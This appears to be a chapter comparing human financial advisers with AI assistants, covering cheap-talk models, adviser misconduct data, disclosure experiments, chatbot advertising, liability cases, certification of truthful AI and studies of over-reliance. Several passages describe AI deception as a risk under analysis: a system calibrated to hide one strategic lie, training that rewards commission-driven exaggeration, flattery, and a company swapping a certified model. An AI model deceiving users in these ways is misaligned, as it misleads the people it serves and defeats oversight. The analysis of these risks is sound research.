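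### Brokers and investment advisers

US law distinguishes *brokers* from *investment advisers*. A broker buys and sells securities, such as shares and bonds, for customers, often earning a commission on each trade. An investment adviser charges for advice. Customers can easily confuse the two, because about 84% of active investment advisers are also registered as brokers (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016, *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*).

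Brokers and investment advisers used to have very different duties. A broker had to recommend *suitable* investments, while an investment adviser had, and still has, a *fiduciary* duty to put the client's interests first. Suppose two funds hold the same shares, but one charges 0.1% a year and the other charges 1% and pays the broker a commission. Both might suit the customer, so a broker could recommend the expensive one. An investment adviser would struggle to justify that recommendation.

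Since June 2020, the federal rule Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest whenever they recommend something. Brokers may still earn commissions and generally have no duty to monitor the investment afterwards, whereas an investment adviser's duty usually lasts as long as the relationship.

### How much an interested expert can communicate

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models advice without any of these supports. The expert can say anything without penalty and the customer can't check it, but she knows what his interests are. Economists call this *cheap talk*.

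*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) sets out the standard version. In the saver's case, the best share of her money to put into the stock market is *θ*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the adviser knows it. She wants to invest exactly *θ*. He earns a commission, so he wants her to invest *θ* + *b*, where *b* is his bias. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the share she invests and the share that person wanted.

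Take a bias of 0.1. If the saver believed any figure the adviser gave, he would add 10 percentage points to the true one. Knowing this, she would subtract 10, so he would add 20, and so on. Exact figures therefore can't be believed, but a vaguer report can. Suppose he says only "low" or "high", with the boundary at *a*. On hearing "low" she invests the middle of the lower range, *a*/2, and on hearing "high" she invests (1 + *a*)/2. An adviser who finds that *θ* is exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between the two words, so the share he wants has to lie halfway between her two responses:

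$$a + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{2} + \frac{1+a}{2}\right), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad a = \frac{1}{2} - 2b$$

With a bias of 0.1, the boundary between "low" and "high" is 30%, and the saver invests 15% after hearing "low" or 65% after hearing "high". If the right share is 25%, the adviser wants 35%, which is closer to 15% than to 65%, so he truthfully says "low". If the right share is 35%, he wants 45% and truthfully says "high".

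He can't add a third word. The same condition makes each range wider than the one below it by 4*b*, or 0.4 here, so three ranges would take up at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and only 1 is available. In general, *N* different messages are possible only if

$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1$$

The adviser could use ten messages only if the bias were less than 0.6 percentage points. At a bias of 0.25, the boundary falls to zero and the saver learns nothing from the adviser.

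The table gives the saver's typical error (the square root of her average squared error) in percentage points.

| What happens | Bias of 0.1 | Bias of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| She ignores the adviser and invests half | 29 | 29 |
| He says "low" or "high" | 18 | Not possible |
| She lets him decide | 10 | 23 |
| He tells her the exact truth | 0 | 0 |

If the adviser's bias is small, the saver does better by letting him decide than by trying to correct for it, because her suspicion makes his advice less informative, and that hurts her more than his commission does. Her suspicion hurts him too. When she knows the truth, she chooses a share 10 points from the one he wants, but when he says only "low" or "high", the typical gap is 20 points. Both would gain if he could commit to telling the truth, and a legal duty or the threat of a penalty can partly bind him to do so.

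Moreno de Barreda shows that a saver who does some research of her own can end up making worse decisions. In her example, the right answer is 0, ½ or 1, and the expert wants the customer to choose a number ⅓ higher. If the customer has no other information, the expert admits it when the answer is 0, because claiming otherwise would make her choose ¾, which is too high even for him. If she also has a fairly accurate signal of her own, the same claim would make her choose only about ½ or 0.65, so the expert can exaggerate without pushing her too high. She can then no longer believe him, and her average squared error rises from 0.042 to 0.071. By the same reasoning, a saver who consults a chatbot before she meets a broker could learn less from the broker, though only if the broker has no other reason to be honest.

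### What advisers do in practice

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) tested real advisers by having trained auditors pose as clients. Each auditor presented one of several portfolios. Some contained mistakes that would earn an adviser money, such as chasing funds with high recent returns. Others ran against the adviser's interests, such as a portfolio of index funds, which track the whole market at very low fees.

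The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that were profitable for the advisers. They encouraged chasing returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio. The last result is the most telling because those clients had little to gain from a change. The auditors couldn't see why the advisers made these recommendations, so some advisers may have sincerely believed in the funds they sold.

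Egan and colleagues studied more serious failings, using the public records of all 1.2 million people registered as financial advisers in the US between 2005 and 2015, including brokers. Of the 23 kinds of disclosure in those records, they counted only six as misconduct, among them criminal offences, regulatory offences and disputes resolved in the customer's favour. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. The median settlement paid to customers was $40,000.

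Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. If 7% of advisers are past offenders, they account for roughly 35% of new offences. A customer could therefore avoid about a third of the risk by looking up advisers' records, which is free, and choosing someone with a clean one. Advisers with clean records would still commit the other two thirds of new offences.

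Employers punished misconduct. Almost half of the advisers who committed it had left their firm by the following year, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed more offenders. At some large firms, more than one adviser in seven had a record of misconduct, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors.

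Egan and colleagues suggest that firms with bad records can survive because many customers don't know that the records exist or how to read them. Honest firms then compete for careful customers, while others specialise in less careful ones. In line with this, misconduct was 19% more common in counties with below-average incomes and education. The pattern also held among investment advisers, who have a fiduciary duty to their clients, so that duty doesn't seem to be enough to prevent misconduct. The data cover only detected misconduct, so they can miss cases where customers never realised they were cheated.

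### When disclosing a conflict backfires

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure by the expert. In the cheap-talk model, disclosure should help because a customer who knows the expert's bias can allow for it.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice less reliable. In their experiments, people estimated how much money was in a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely gave them suggestions, and some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Disclosure made the advice more biased, and recipients who knew about the conflict still discounted the biased advice too little.

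Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jar holds $20. An adviser with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggests $22, and the recipient, mildly cautious, takes off $1 and guesses $21. When the adviser has to disclose the conflict, he suggests $26. The recipient is now more cautious and takes off $3, but her guess of $23 is further from the true value.

Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Some expect recipients to discount their advice and exaggerate to compensate, while others feel that the warning has given them moral permission. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in experiments. The harm to recipients is less certain than the exaggeration. FORRT's record of attempts to repeat the 2011 study, which has the same title, lists a 2019 replication by Sah as successful,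 but Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure made recipients' estimates higher or less accurate.

Disclosure can also put social pressure on the customer. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in six experiments (*The Burden of Disclosure*) that people could trust advice less after learning of an adviser's conflict of interest and yet feel more pressure to follow it. If a broker mentions that he earns a commission on a fund, a customer who turns the fund down may feel she is denying him the money.

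Disclosure works better when experts can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein report three experiments in which advisers who would have to disclose a conflict avoided it, so that they could truthfully report having none. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, describes another experiment with coin jars, in which advisers had reputations to protect. The results suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

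### Advertising and commissions in chatbots

Chatbot companies now face the same choice about conflicts of interest. Google began placing ads in its AI-written search summaries in 2024. In September 2025, OpenAI began letting users buy products inside ChatGPT and charging the merchants a fee, which gave it an interest in whether a conversation ended in a sale. In January 2026, it said it would test ads in the US in the free version of ChatGPT and the cheapest subscription. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence the answers. A month later, Anthropic announced that Claude would carry no ads or paid product placements.

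A labelled ad below an independent answer does less harm than a commission that shapes the answer, because the user can ignore the ad. But a company that keeps ads out of its answers can still have conflicts of interest. A company that earns money from ads gains from longer conversations and from not upsetting its advertisers, and one that sells subscriptions gains from telling people what they want to hear.

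The cheap-talk model gives a rough idea of how much less a user could rely on an assistant that earns a commission. If the bias were small, the user could still believe the assistant about large differences, such as whether a family needs travel insurance at all, but not about small ones, such as which of two similar policies is better. The model assumes that the customer knows how large the bias is, and chatbot users rarely do.

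The disclosure experiments apply only partly to language models. A model may not feel licensed to exaggerate, but training could teach it to exaggerate strategically without anyone intending it. If a company rewards replies that lead to purchases, and users discount recommendations marked "sponsored", replies that exaggerate enough to overcome the discount will earn the most reward. The finding about avoidable conflicts is more encouraging. A company that has to reveal its commissions has a reason to refuse them and advertise that it has done so, much as Anthropic did with its pledge.

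### Tests in place of licences

A licensed adviser has passed an examination, and a regulator can take away their right to practise. The examination covers a small sample of what advisers do, and it can't test how they will behave when a commission is at stake. Auditors can find out, but they have to book and attend meetings with advisers. Two advisers who give different advice may also differ in many ways besides their pay, so it is hard to tell whether pay explains the difference.

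AI systems are much easier to audit than human advisers. A tester can hold the same conversation with a chatbot thousands of times and change a single detail, such as which of two funds pays the company a commission. Nobody could run this test on a human adviser, who would remember the first conversation. If the commission makes the chatbot recommend a fund 55% of the time instead of 50%, about 1,600 conversations of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

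A system can have good average results and still tell a rare, deliberate falsehood. Evans and colleagues describe a system that assigns 90% confidence to nine statements it knows to be true and to one it knows to be false. Nine of the ten are true, so its confidence matches its results perfectly, but it has badly misled its listeners about the tenth, which it can choose for the greatest effect. They compare this to a person who is scrupulously truthful for years so that people will believe one important lie. A tester therefore has to look specifically at the questions where the system would gain most from a falsehood.

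Copies of an AI system also make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 human advisers each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a new tax rule. About ten will get it wrong, and their clients will almost certainly find out if they ask a second adviser. If a single model advises everybody and has the same 1% chance of misreading the rule, there is a 1% chance that all the advice is wrong. The average number of errors is the same, but asking another copy won't reveal the mistake. However, once somebody reports the error, the company can correct every copy at once, whereas a professional body has to reach its members one by one.

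### Reputation

Evans and colleagues expect competition for customers to help make companies' AI systems truthful, but not to be enough on its own. Customers can't pay to avoid falsehoods they never notice, research on truthfulness benefits competitors who didn't pay for it, and much of the gain from truthful systems goes to society at large. Evans and colleagues also point out that corruption remains common in many countries, even though customers would presumably prefer honest companies.

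The records of financial advisers support this caution. They are public and free, and they predict misconduct well, but many customers don't use them. A chatbot's test results are harder to interpret than a list of settled complaints, so chatbot users could divide in the same way, with careful users choosing well-tested assistants and others using whatever comes with their phone or their bank's website.

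Reputation is in one way a better check on AI than on human advisers, because millions of people use the same chatbot and can compare its answers. A human adviser may have a few hundred clients, most of whom never meet. An obvious fault in a chatbot becomes news within days, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery. But a slight bias towards products that pay a commission could go unnoticed for years, because no single answer looks wrong.

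### Who pays for a false answer

Courts have begun to decide who is liable when an AI system says something false. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

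Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The airline could have prevented the mistake for all its customers, even though this one could have avoided it with one click.

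In *Walters v. OpenAI*, by contrast, a court in Georgia ruled for the company in May 2025. ChatGPT had told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation, but the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. The court found that the journalist had seen OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and that he had neither believed the claim nor published it. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had suffered any loss.

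Moffatt relied on a company's statement about its own fares and lost money, whereas nobody relied on the statement about Walters. A user who relied on a general chatbot and was harmed would present a harder case than either. The ruling for OpenAI suggests that warnings would weaken that user's claim, which rewards companies for the disclaimers that Carson and colleagues criticise.

A German court took a stricter view of statements that an AI system publishes itself. In September 2025, the regional court in Hamburg issued an interim injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok posted a false claim on the social network X about how the campaign group Campact was funded. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement. Professionals who pass on false AI answers can be liable too. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting court decisions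 that ChatGPT had invented and then standing by them.

Liability encourages care only if the expected cost is high enough. Suppose an airline's chatbot misleads 1,000 customers, who lose C$650 each. If one customer in 100 goes to a tribunal and wins, the airline pays C$6,500 and keeps C$643,500. Small losses spread across many customers therefore call for regulators or class-action lawsuits.

Punishing a company is also less direct than punishing the person who lied. Evans and colleagues note that an employee who lies to customers may be personally liable, and that a firm that needs many employees to lie risks one of them reporting it. An AI system has no money, licence or career to lose, and it can mislead a million customers without a human accomplice. The company can plausibly blame a profitable falsehood on a malfunction. Many laws against lying also require an intention to deceive, which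 is hard to prove for a machine. This is one reason Evans and colleagues prefer a rule against negligent falsehoods, which applies regardless of intent.

Damages are paid after the harm, and people also need a practical way to get errors corrected. In *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, Alglave (2026) gives the example of her grandmother renewing a passport through an AI system. To have reason to trust the system, her grandmother needs to know that the passport office is answerable for the process, that she can challenge a rejection, and that somebody will correct mistakes.

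### Certification and adjudication

Evans and colleagues propose two kinds of institution to enforce standards of truthfulness. A *certifier* examines an AI system before its release and decides whether it is reliably truthful. An *adjudicator* judges challenged statements after release. Examinations and complaint hearings do roughly the same jobs for financial advisers.

| | Certifier | Adjudicator |
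|---|---|---|
| What it examines | The whole system, before release | Individual statements, after release |
| What it needs | Full access to the system | Recordings of statements and their context |
| What gives it force | Different treatment for uncertified systems | Penalties for violations |
| Main practical difficulty | Ensuring that the company releases the system it submitted | Judging large numbers of statements |
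| Main danger | Blocking new designs it can't evaluate | Censoring individual claims |

The human adviser who passes an examination is the one who meets the client, but a company could submit a truthful AI model for certification and then deploy a different one. Users can't inspect software that runs on the company's computers. The company could run the model on hardware controlled by a third party, which would confirm that the deployed model is the certified one. If the company doesn't do this, Evans and colleagues suggest occasional audits, with penalties severe enough to deter a switch, including loss of the certificate.

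The user would then need to confirm only who runs the system and whether that company has a valid, unrevoked certificate. Software could check this automatically. A company can prove that a statement came from its system by adding a digital signature that only it can produce. Evans and colleagues also suggest having independent testers try to provoke falsehoods from released systems, which would help catch a company that had swapped its model.

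Effective enforcement would change what a user can learn from silence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which an expert can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose the hat shop's assistant can't state falsehoods, and the shop wants customers to believe that a hat blocks UVA. If the hat did block it, the assistant would say so. A customer who hears nothing about UVA can therefore infer that the hat probably lets it through, if he thinks of UVA and knows that the assistant has the information.

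Certification could be voluntary or compulsory. A voluntary certificate is cheaper and leaves room for new designs, but the evidence on advisers suggests that it would mainly protect people who are already careful. Evans and colleagues suggest that a compulsory standard could apply within one app store or one use, such as AI sales agents in the travel industry, before anyone tries it across a whole country. It seems better to start with such narrow rules, because the relevant facts, such as fares and refund terms, are easy to establish.

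They also warn that a standard can be expensive to meet but easy to evade, which puts honest companies at a disadvantage to those that evade it. Private certifiers competing under a government-set minimum might keep the cost down, but a certifier paid by the companies it examines would have its own conflict of interest.

### The danger of political capture

People have a reason to take control of an institution that can decide which statements are true. Evans and colleagues describe a scenario in which a government appoints sympathetic judges to the adjudicating body, and they rule that a convenient falsehood is true. Later judges follow the precedent, and companies train their models on past rulings. The error could long outlast the government, and users would be unusually confident in it because they knew the systems were certified.

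The rules would restrict only what AI systems state, but Evans and colleagues worry that controls could spread to human speech, for instance if people had to have their own statements confirmed by a certified assistant. They suggest several protections:

- AI systems should be free to express almost any view with a suitable caveat, including that the adjudicator would probably consider it false.
- Adjudicators should base their rulings on evidence, not on earlier rulings, and be able to reverse them.
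- Several separate bodies, or a decentralised one like Wikipedia, should share the work.

The last suggestion has a drawback, since having more bodies makes it harder to capture all of them but easier to capture at least one. The first offers the clearest warning sign, because a government that bans a claim even when it comes with caveats is no longer trying to prevent deception. Alglave similarly thinks it would be unwise to impose "sources of truth" on AI systems, and argues that the users of a personal assistant should be free to choose which sources it consults.

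The danger is more serious on politically contested subjects. Many politicians would care how an adjudicator ruled on vaccines or the minimum wage, but few care how it rules on an airline's refund policy. Evans and colleagues point out that many of the benefits of truthful AI come from uncontroversial subjects, so an adjudicator could still be useful if it avoided contested ones.

### AI as a broker

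Evans and colleagues suggest that if people had good reason to believe what an AI system told them, it could act as a trusted third party in deals between people who don't trust each other, as well as giving advice.

Their example is the sale of a used car, where only the seller knows its condition. Suppose half of all cars are good and half are bad, with these values:

| | Worth to the owner | Worth to a buyer |
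|---|---|---|
| Good car | £5,000 | £6,000 |
| Bad car | £2,000 | £2,500 |

A buyer who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay at most their average value, £4,250. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars are sold. If both sides believed an AI system that had inspected a good car and its service records, the system could report that the car is good. They could then agree on £5,500, which is £500 more than the car is worth to the seller and £500 less than it is worth to the buyer. The system could also keep everything else about the seller private, which a human inspector might not do.

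The same approach could help auditors detect fraud, or let scientists prove that they had collected their data as described. Evans and colleagues also answer the objection that nobody would believe a distrusted seller who claims to use a truthful system. A buyer might suspect a dealer of exaggerating about a car but doubt that he would risk his certificate by lying about which AI system he uses. If so, the certified system can rule out exaggerations about the car.

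A truthful broker can vouch only for what it can check. Suppose that, instead of inspecting the car, it privately asks each side for the worst price they would accept, and proposes the midpoint if a deal is possible. If both answer honestly, the seller of the good car names £5,000, the buyer names £6,000, and the price is £5,500. But a seller who claims a minimum of £5,800 would get £5,900. If the buyer also lies and claims a maximum of £5,200, the broker will truthfully report that their stated limits don't overlap, and both will lose a deal that would have benefited them.

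An AI broker needs the same safeguards as a human broker. If it earned a percentage of the price, its owner would gain from high prices. If the dealer supplied it, the buyer would want to know who had trained it and for what purpose.

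## How people actually rely on AI answers

People often follow AI advice as readily when it is wrong as when it is right, unless they soon find out which it was. To measure this, researchers compare what people do in each case:

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows the answer | Appropriate | *Over-reliance* |
| The person rejects the answer | *Under-reliance* | Appropriate |

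*Appropriate reliance* means following the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones. It differs from justified reliance, which depends on the evidence a person had at the time. Someone is justified in repeating a film date from a model that is right 99% of the time, but if this date is wrong, it counts as over-reliance in an experiment.

A full test of how people rely on AI needs both right and wrong answers. If the AI in an experiment is always wrong, a person who rejects every answer gets a perfect score, though the same habit would make a good assistant useless to her.

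### Learning from an assistant's mistakes

The study in which Jones and colleagues found flattery so persuasive mainly tested whether people learn how far to rely on an adviser. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded how many people switched.

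| Participants | Heard the right answer after each conversation? | Fifth question | Switched if the adviser had been right so far | Switched if it had been wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 students | Yes | One they were unsure about | 95% | 61% |
| 128 students | No | One they were unsure about | 90% | 89% |
| 106 students | Yes | One they were sure about and had right | 67% | 21% |
| 97 students | No | One they were sure about and had right | 38% | 48% |

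Participants who heard the right answers learned to rely less on a bad adviser. Those who didn't hear them followed an adviser about equally often whether it had been right four times or wrong four times. (The 10-point gap in the last row could be due to chance.) Even with feedback, 61% of the unsure participants followed an adviser that had not yet been right, compared with about 40% who would have switched by chance.

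A good record could also lead participants to follow wrong advice. In the last two rows, the participant's first answer was always right, so an adviser that had been right four times was now wrong. Two thirds of the participants who had seen confirmation of its good record still followed it. That record gave them a reason to trust the adviser, which is why a rare lie from a usually truthful system is so hard to guard against.

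Reliance on the adviser mostly started high and then fell. Among people who disagreed with the always-wrong adviser in the first experiment, it persuaded 56% in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The second experiment, which gave no feedback, showed no clear trend.

People who noticed a problem did not always act on it. Participants in the second experiment rated the always-wrong adviser as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but followed it just as often. With feedback, people saw the errors more clearly but couldn't tell what caused them. They thought the adviser was about equally likely to be mistaken or to have been instructed to argue for wrong answers, although only the second was true.

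The percentages are weak evidence of how often people follow wrong advice in everyday life, because the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible, allowed it to invent facts, and barred participants from looking anything up. They also chose questions that people found hard, so that the average participant got only about half of them right. The evidence for the effect of feedback is stronger, because the third experiment assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often slow or missing. A person who asks a chatbot about her diet or career may wait years for a result, and even then she won't know how much the advice contributed to it.

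### Human and AI advisers compared

In a fourth experiment, 263 people recruited online got advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them heard the right answer after each conversation. Across the five conversations, they ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. In the fifth conversation, where the adviser always disagreed with them and was right half of the time, the results were:

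| Adviser | Switched when the adviser was right | Switched when the adviser was wrong | Final answers that were right (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 58% |
| Another participant | 65% | 33% | 66% |

The last column follows from the other two, because a participant could end up right either by accepting right advice or by rejecting wrong advice. The model changed more minds, but the people who talked to a human ended up right more often. Human advisers were least convincing when they had to argue for a wrong answer they had rejected themselves, succeeding 26% of the time. The experiment was too small to establish that people are more selective with human advisers, so the eight-point gap may not be real.

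Rejecting more advice wouldn't necessarily have helped. The participants who talked to GPT-5 rejected 37% of its wrong answers but also 22% of its right ones. If they judged a model in the same way when it was right in a share *a* of disagreements, the share of their final answers that were right would be

$$0.78a + 0.37(1-a)$$

When people disagree with a model, following it every time would make them right as often as using their own judgement if the model were right in about 63% of disagreements. If it were right in 80%, their own judgement would make them right in 70%, so they would do better to follow every answer. As models become more accurate, under-reliance therefore accounts for more of people's mistakes with them.

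### When the truth is more convincing

People can sometimes tell good arguments from bad ones without feedback, but only on questions where they already feel confident. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, before the adviser had a track record, it persuaded 84% of people when it argued for the right answer and 57% when it argued for the wrong one. In the third experiment, some participants got only a one-line message naming the supposed answer, and they accepted false messages about as often as true ones. People seem to need both some knowledge of the subject and an argument to test against it. This is discouraging for people's reliance on chatbots, because they mostly ask them about things they don't know.

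In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with a language model that argued either for or against it. The models substantially raised or lowered belief in the theories, and arguing against a theory was not consistently more effective than arguing for it. Participants rated the model as more informative when it promoted the theory, and afterwards trusted AI more.

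Arguments against a conspiracy theory did better than arguments for it on other measures. They more often changed people's minds by a large amount, and a later correction could undo the effect of the arguments in favour. The arguments against also had a large positive effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote. The arguments in favour had little effect on the posts, so people may come to half believe a claim without being ready to repeat it in public.

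Wrong advice can also make people more certain. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 people, according to PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, a Hungarian news report from July 2026. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and gave them AI advice that was consistently wrong. With that advice, participants were right a third as often and felt more than twice as confident. Few people remember such details or have much reason to care about them, so the effect is probably near its maximum here. But the rise in confidence is worrying, because people who feel sure see no reason to check the advice.

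### Tone, length and familiarity

Without feedback or knowledge of the subject, people have to judge an answer by other cues, and a language model's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), published by Penn State, describes an experiment in which Liao and Sundar tested the effect of a conversational style on 477 people who thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent the assistant one question from a prepared list and got false information. People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational, even if the claim was absurd, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

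Both versions gave false information, so the style didn't indicate whether an answer was accurate. But because nobody received a true answer, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style also makes people accept more correct answers. If it does, it would reduce under-reliance as well as increase over-reliance.

Studies of chatbot friendliness don't all agree. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that a warm manner made people more likely to agree with a chatbot's incorrect answers. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave people a difficult quiz and found that politeness made them less susceptible to a chatbot's errors. Both results could be right, because a chatbot can be polite without being warm or chatty, but neither supports a general rule that friendlier assistants mislead people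 more.

People also respond to the style of an expert. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 US adults advice on personal finance decisions. They wrote each recommendation in three styles (AI assistant, certified financial planner and online community) but kept the facts, figures and main reasoning the same. They also labelled the source correctly, wrongly or not at all. Labelling advice as an expert's made people think the source knew more, but the writing style influenced a wider range of judgements, including how good and how safe the message seemed. When participants ranked the three versions without labels, they preferred the planner's.

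That preference can't reflect better advice, because the recommendation was the same in every version. A chatbot can copy a planner's style without the planner's qualifications or legal duties. It is less clear how much this affects behaviour, because participants only reported whether they would feel comfortable following the advice. Style, label and type of decision together explained no more than 15% of the variation in ratings of quality, trust and intended reliance. Adding participants' other judgements of the advice raised the figure to 83% for intended reliance. But participants gave all these ratings in one short survey, and someone who likes a piece of advice may rate it highly on everything.

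Length may have a similar effect. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', which could be one reason it persuaded more people. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had US adults use ChatGPT to evaluate climate claims and found that they gave more credence to answers with richer content and a more positive tone. Detail is useful if a person checks it, but each extra claim can also be wrong.

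Wang also found that people who already knew ChatGPT well considered its answers more credible. They might have learned from experience that it is usually right, but the experiments on feedback suggest that people learn little from experience if they never discover the errors. Long-term evidence is scarce. Utz (2026) surveyed AI users four times for *Tool or Social Actor?*, starting with 618 people and ending with 485. In each round, how much people enjoyed using an assistant and how intelligent it seemed helped explain how credible they found it. But Utz found no such effect when following the same individuals over time, so the pattern may come from differences between people rather than changes caused by using AI.

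### Errors that people see

A visible mistake is also a cue, and it can lower trust even when the final answer is right. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. In half of the conditions, the adviser initially missed an invalid course choice. Depending on the condition, the adviser then corrected the error alone, found it by asking an AI assistant to check, or was alerted by an AI that monitored the conversation automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

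People who saw an error trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use that adviser again. Their trust in the AI did not rise, even though it had caught the error. Trust in the adviser fell least when the AI monitored the conversation automatically, but the differences between the conditions could be due to chance.

This reaction gives advisers a reason to hide their checks. When a client sees no errors, the adviser may have made none, or nobody may have looked for them. Earlier research found that people can react to machines in the same way, relying less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. This is called *algorithm aversion*, and it can lead people to rely on an algorithm too little if it is still better than the alternative. However, the study by Kim and colleagues used a low-stakes task, course planning, and each participant saw only one session. A client who watched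 an AI catch ten errors might come to value it.

### Warnings, buttons and sources

Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make people more sceptical. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, and clicking it was either required before continuing or optional. The rest had neither. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button. When clicking was optional, nearly half did so.

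The people who chose to click may have already doubted the answer, so the button may not have caused their lower trust. A compulsory check avoids this problem and reaches everyone, but it also takes up people's time when the answer is right, and they might learn to click through it without reading.

Optional fact-checking tools mainly help people who are already inclined to use them. Yazan and colleagues found that people kept relying on a chatbot's answers even when they had such tools. Some participants always checked and others never did. Participants who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, though this may be because they were more careful to begin with.

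Links to sources can affect people who never open them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people over-relied less on answers that listed sources, even though they opened a source only 22–28% of the time. Seeing a reputable source may have been enough to help them judge the answer. The experimenters had made sure that the sources were good and contained correct information. In ordinary AI search, where the cited page often doesn't support the claim, a reputable name beside a false statement could increase over-reliance.

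Warren and colleagues showed 208 online workers eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage and two documents of evidence that they could click to open. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. They named the documents as the most useful information, regardless of whether the AI was right or how certain it was. They also tried to work out how reliable the documents were, although the researchers had removed the names of the sources.

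Participants who trusted the AI less tended to use the documents, while those who trusted it more tended to use its explanations. So the people most at risk of relying too much on the AI may be the least likely to look at evidence, even when it is one click away.

Reading evidence also takes up some of the time that AI is supposed to save. When Warren and colleagues asked people in a pilot test whether each claim was true, people often read the documents and ignored the AI's verdict. The researchers had to change the question and add the time limit to get people to consider the verdict. When people rely on the documents instead, the AI is useful mainly for finding them.

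### Hedges, explanations and thinking first

A model can warn people about a particular answer by expressing doubt. Warren and colleagues cite research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" reduced over-reliance. Whether this leads to better decisions depends on which answers the model hedges. The table compares two hypothetical models that hedge equally often. Each gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and people reject every hedged answer.

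| | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges mostly when wrong | 15 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 85 |
| Hedges at random | 5 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 65 |

Here a right decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Someone who accepted every answer would make 80 right decisions, so random hedging is worse than no hedging. An experiment that counted only over-reliance would not show this, because random hedging still keeps people from accepting five wrong answers. Hedging can therefore help only if the model has been trained to state its confidence accurately.

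Some studies found that explanations help people use AI more efficiently, and others that they increase over-reliance. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants found explanations most helpful when the AI was right or very certain. They opened the documents less often when they had an explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed weak or faulty. Explanations can thus let people skip checking sound answers, as long as they recognise bad explanations. But a convincing explanation of a wrong answer would keep them from checking the evidence that could correct it.

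Another approach, *cognitive forcing*, makes people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. A related design shows the evidence for and against each option without recommending any of them. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that committing to an answer is not enough by itself. All participants chose an answer and rated their confidence before the conversation, yet most of those who were unsure switched. The experiments had no comparison group that got the advice first, so answering beforehand may still have helped. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking hard resisted persuasion best, so whether people keep thinking after the AI answers may matter more than whether they answer first.

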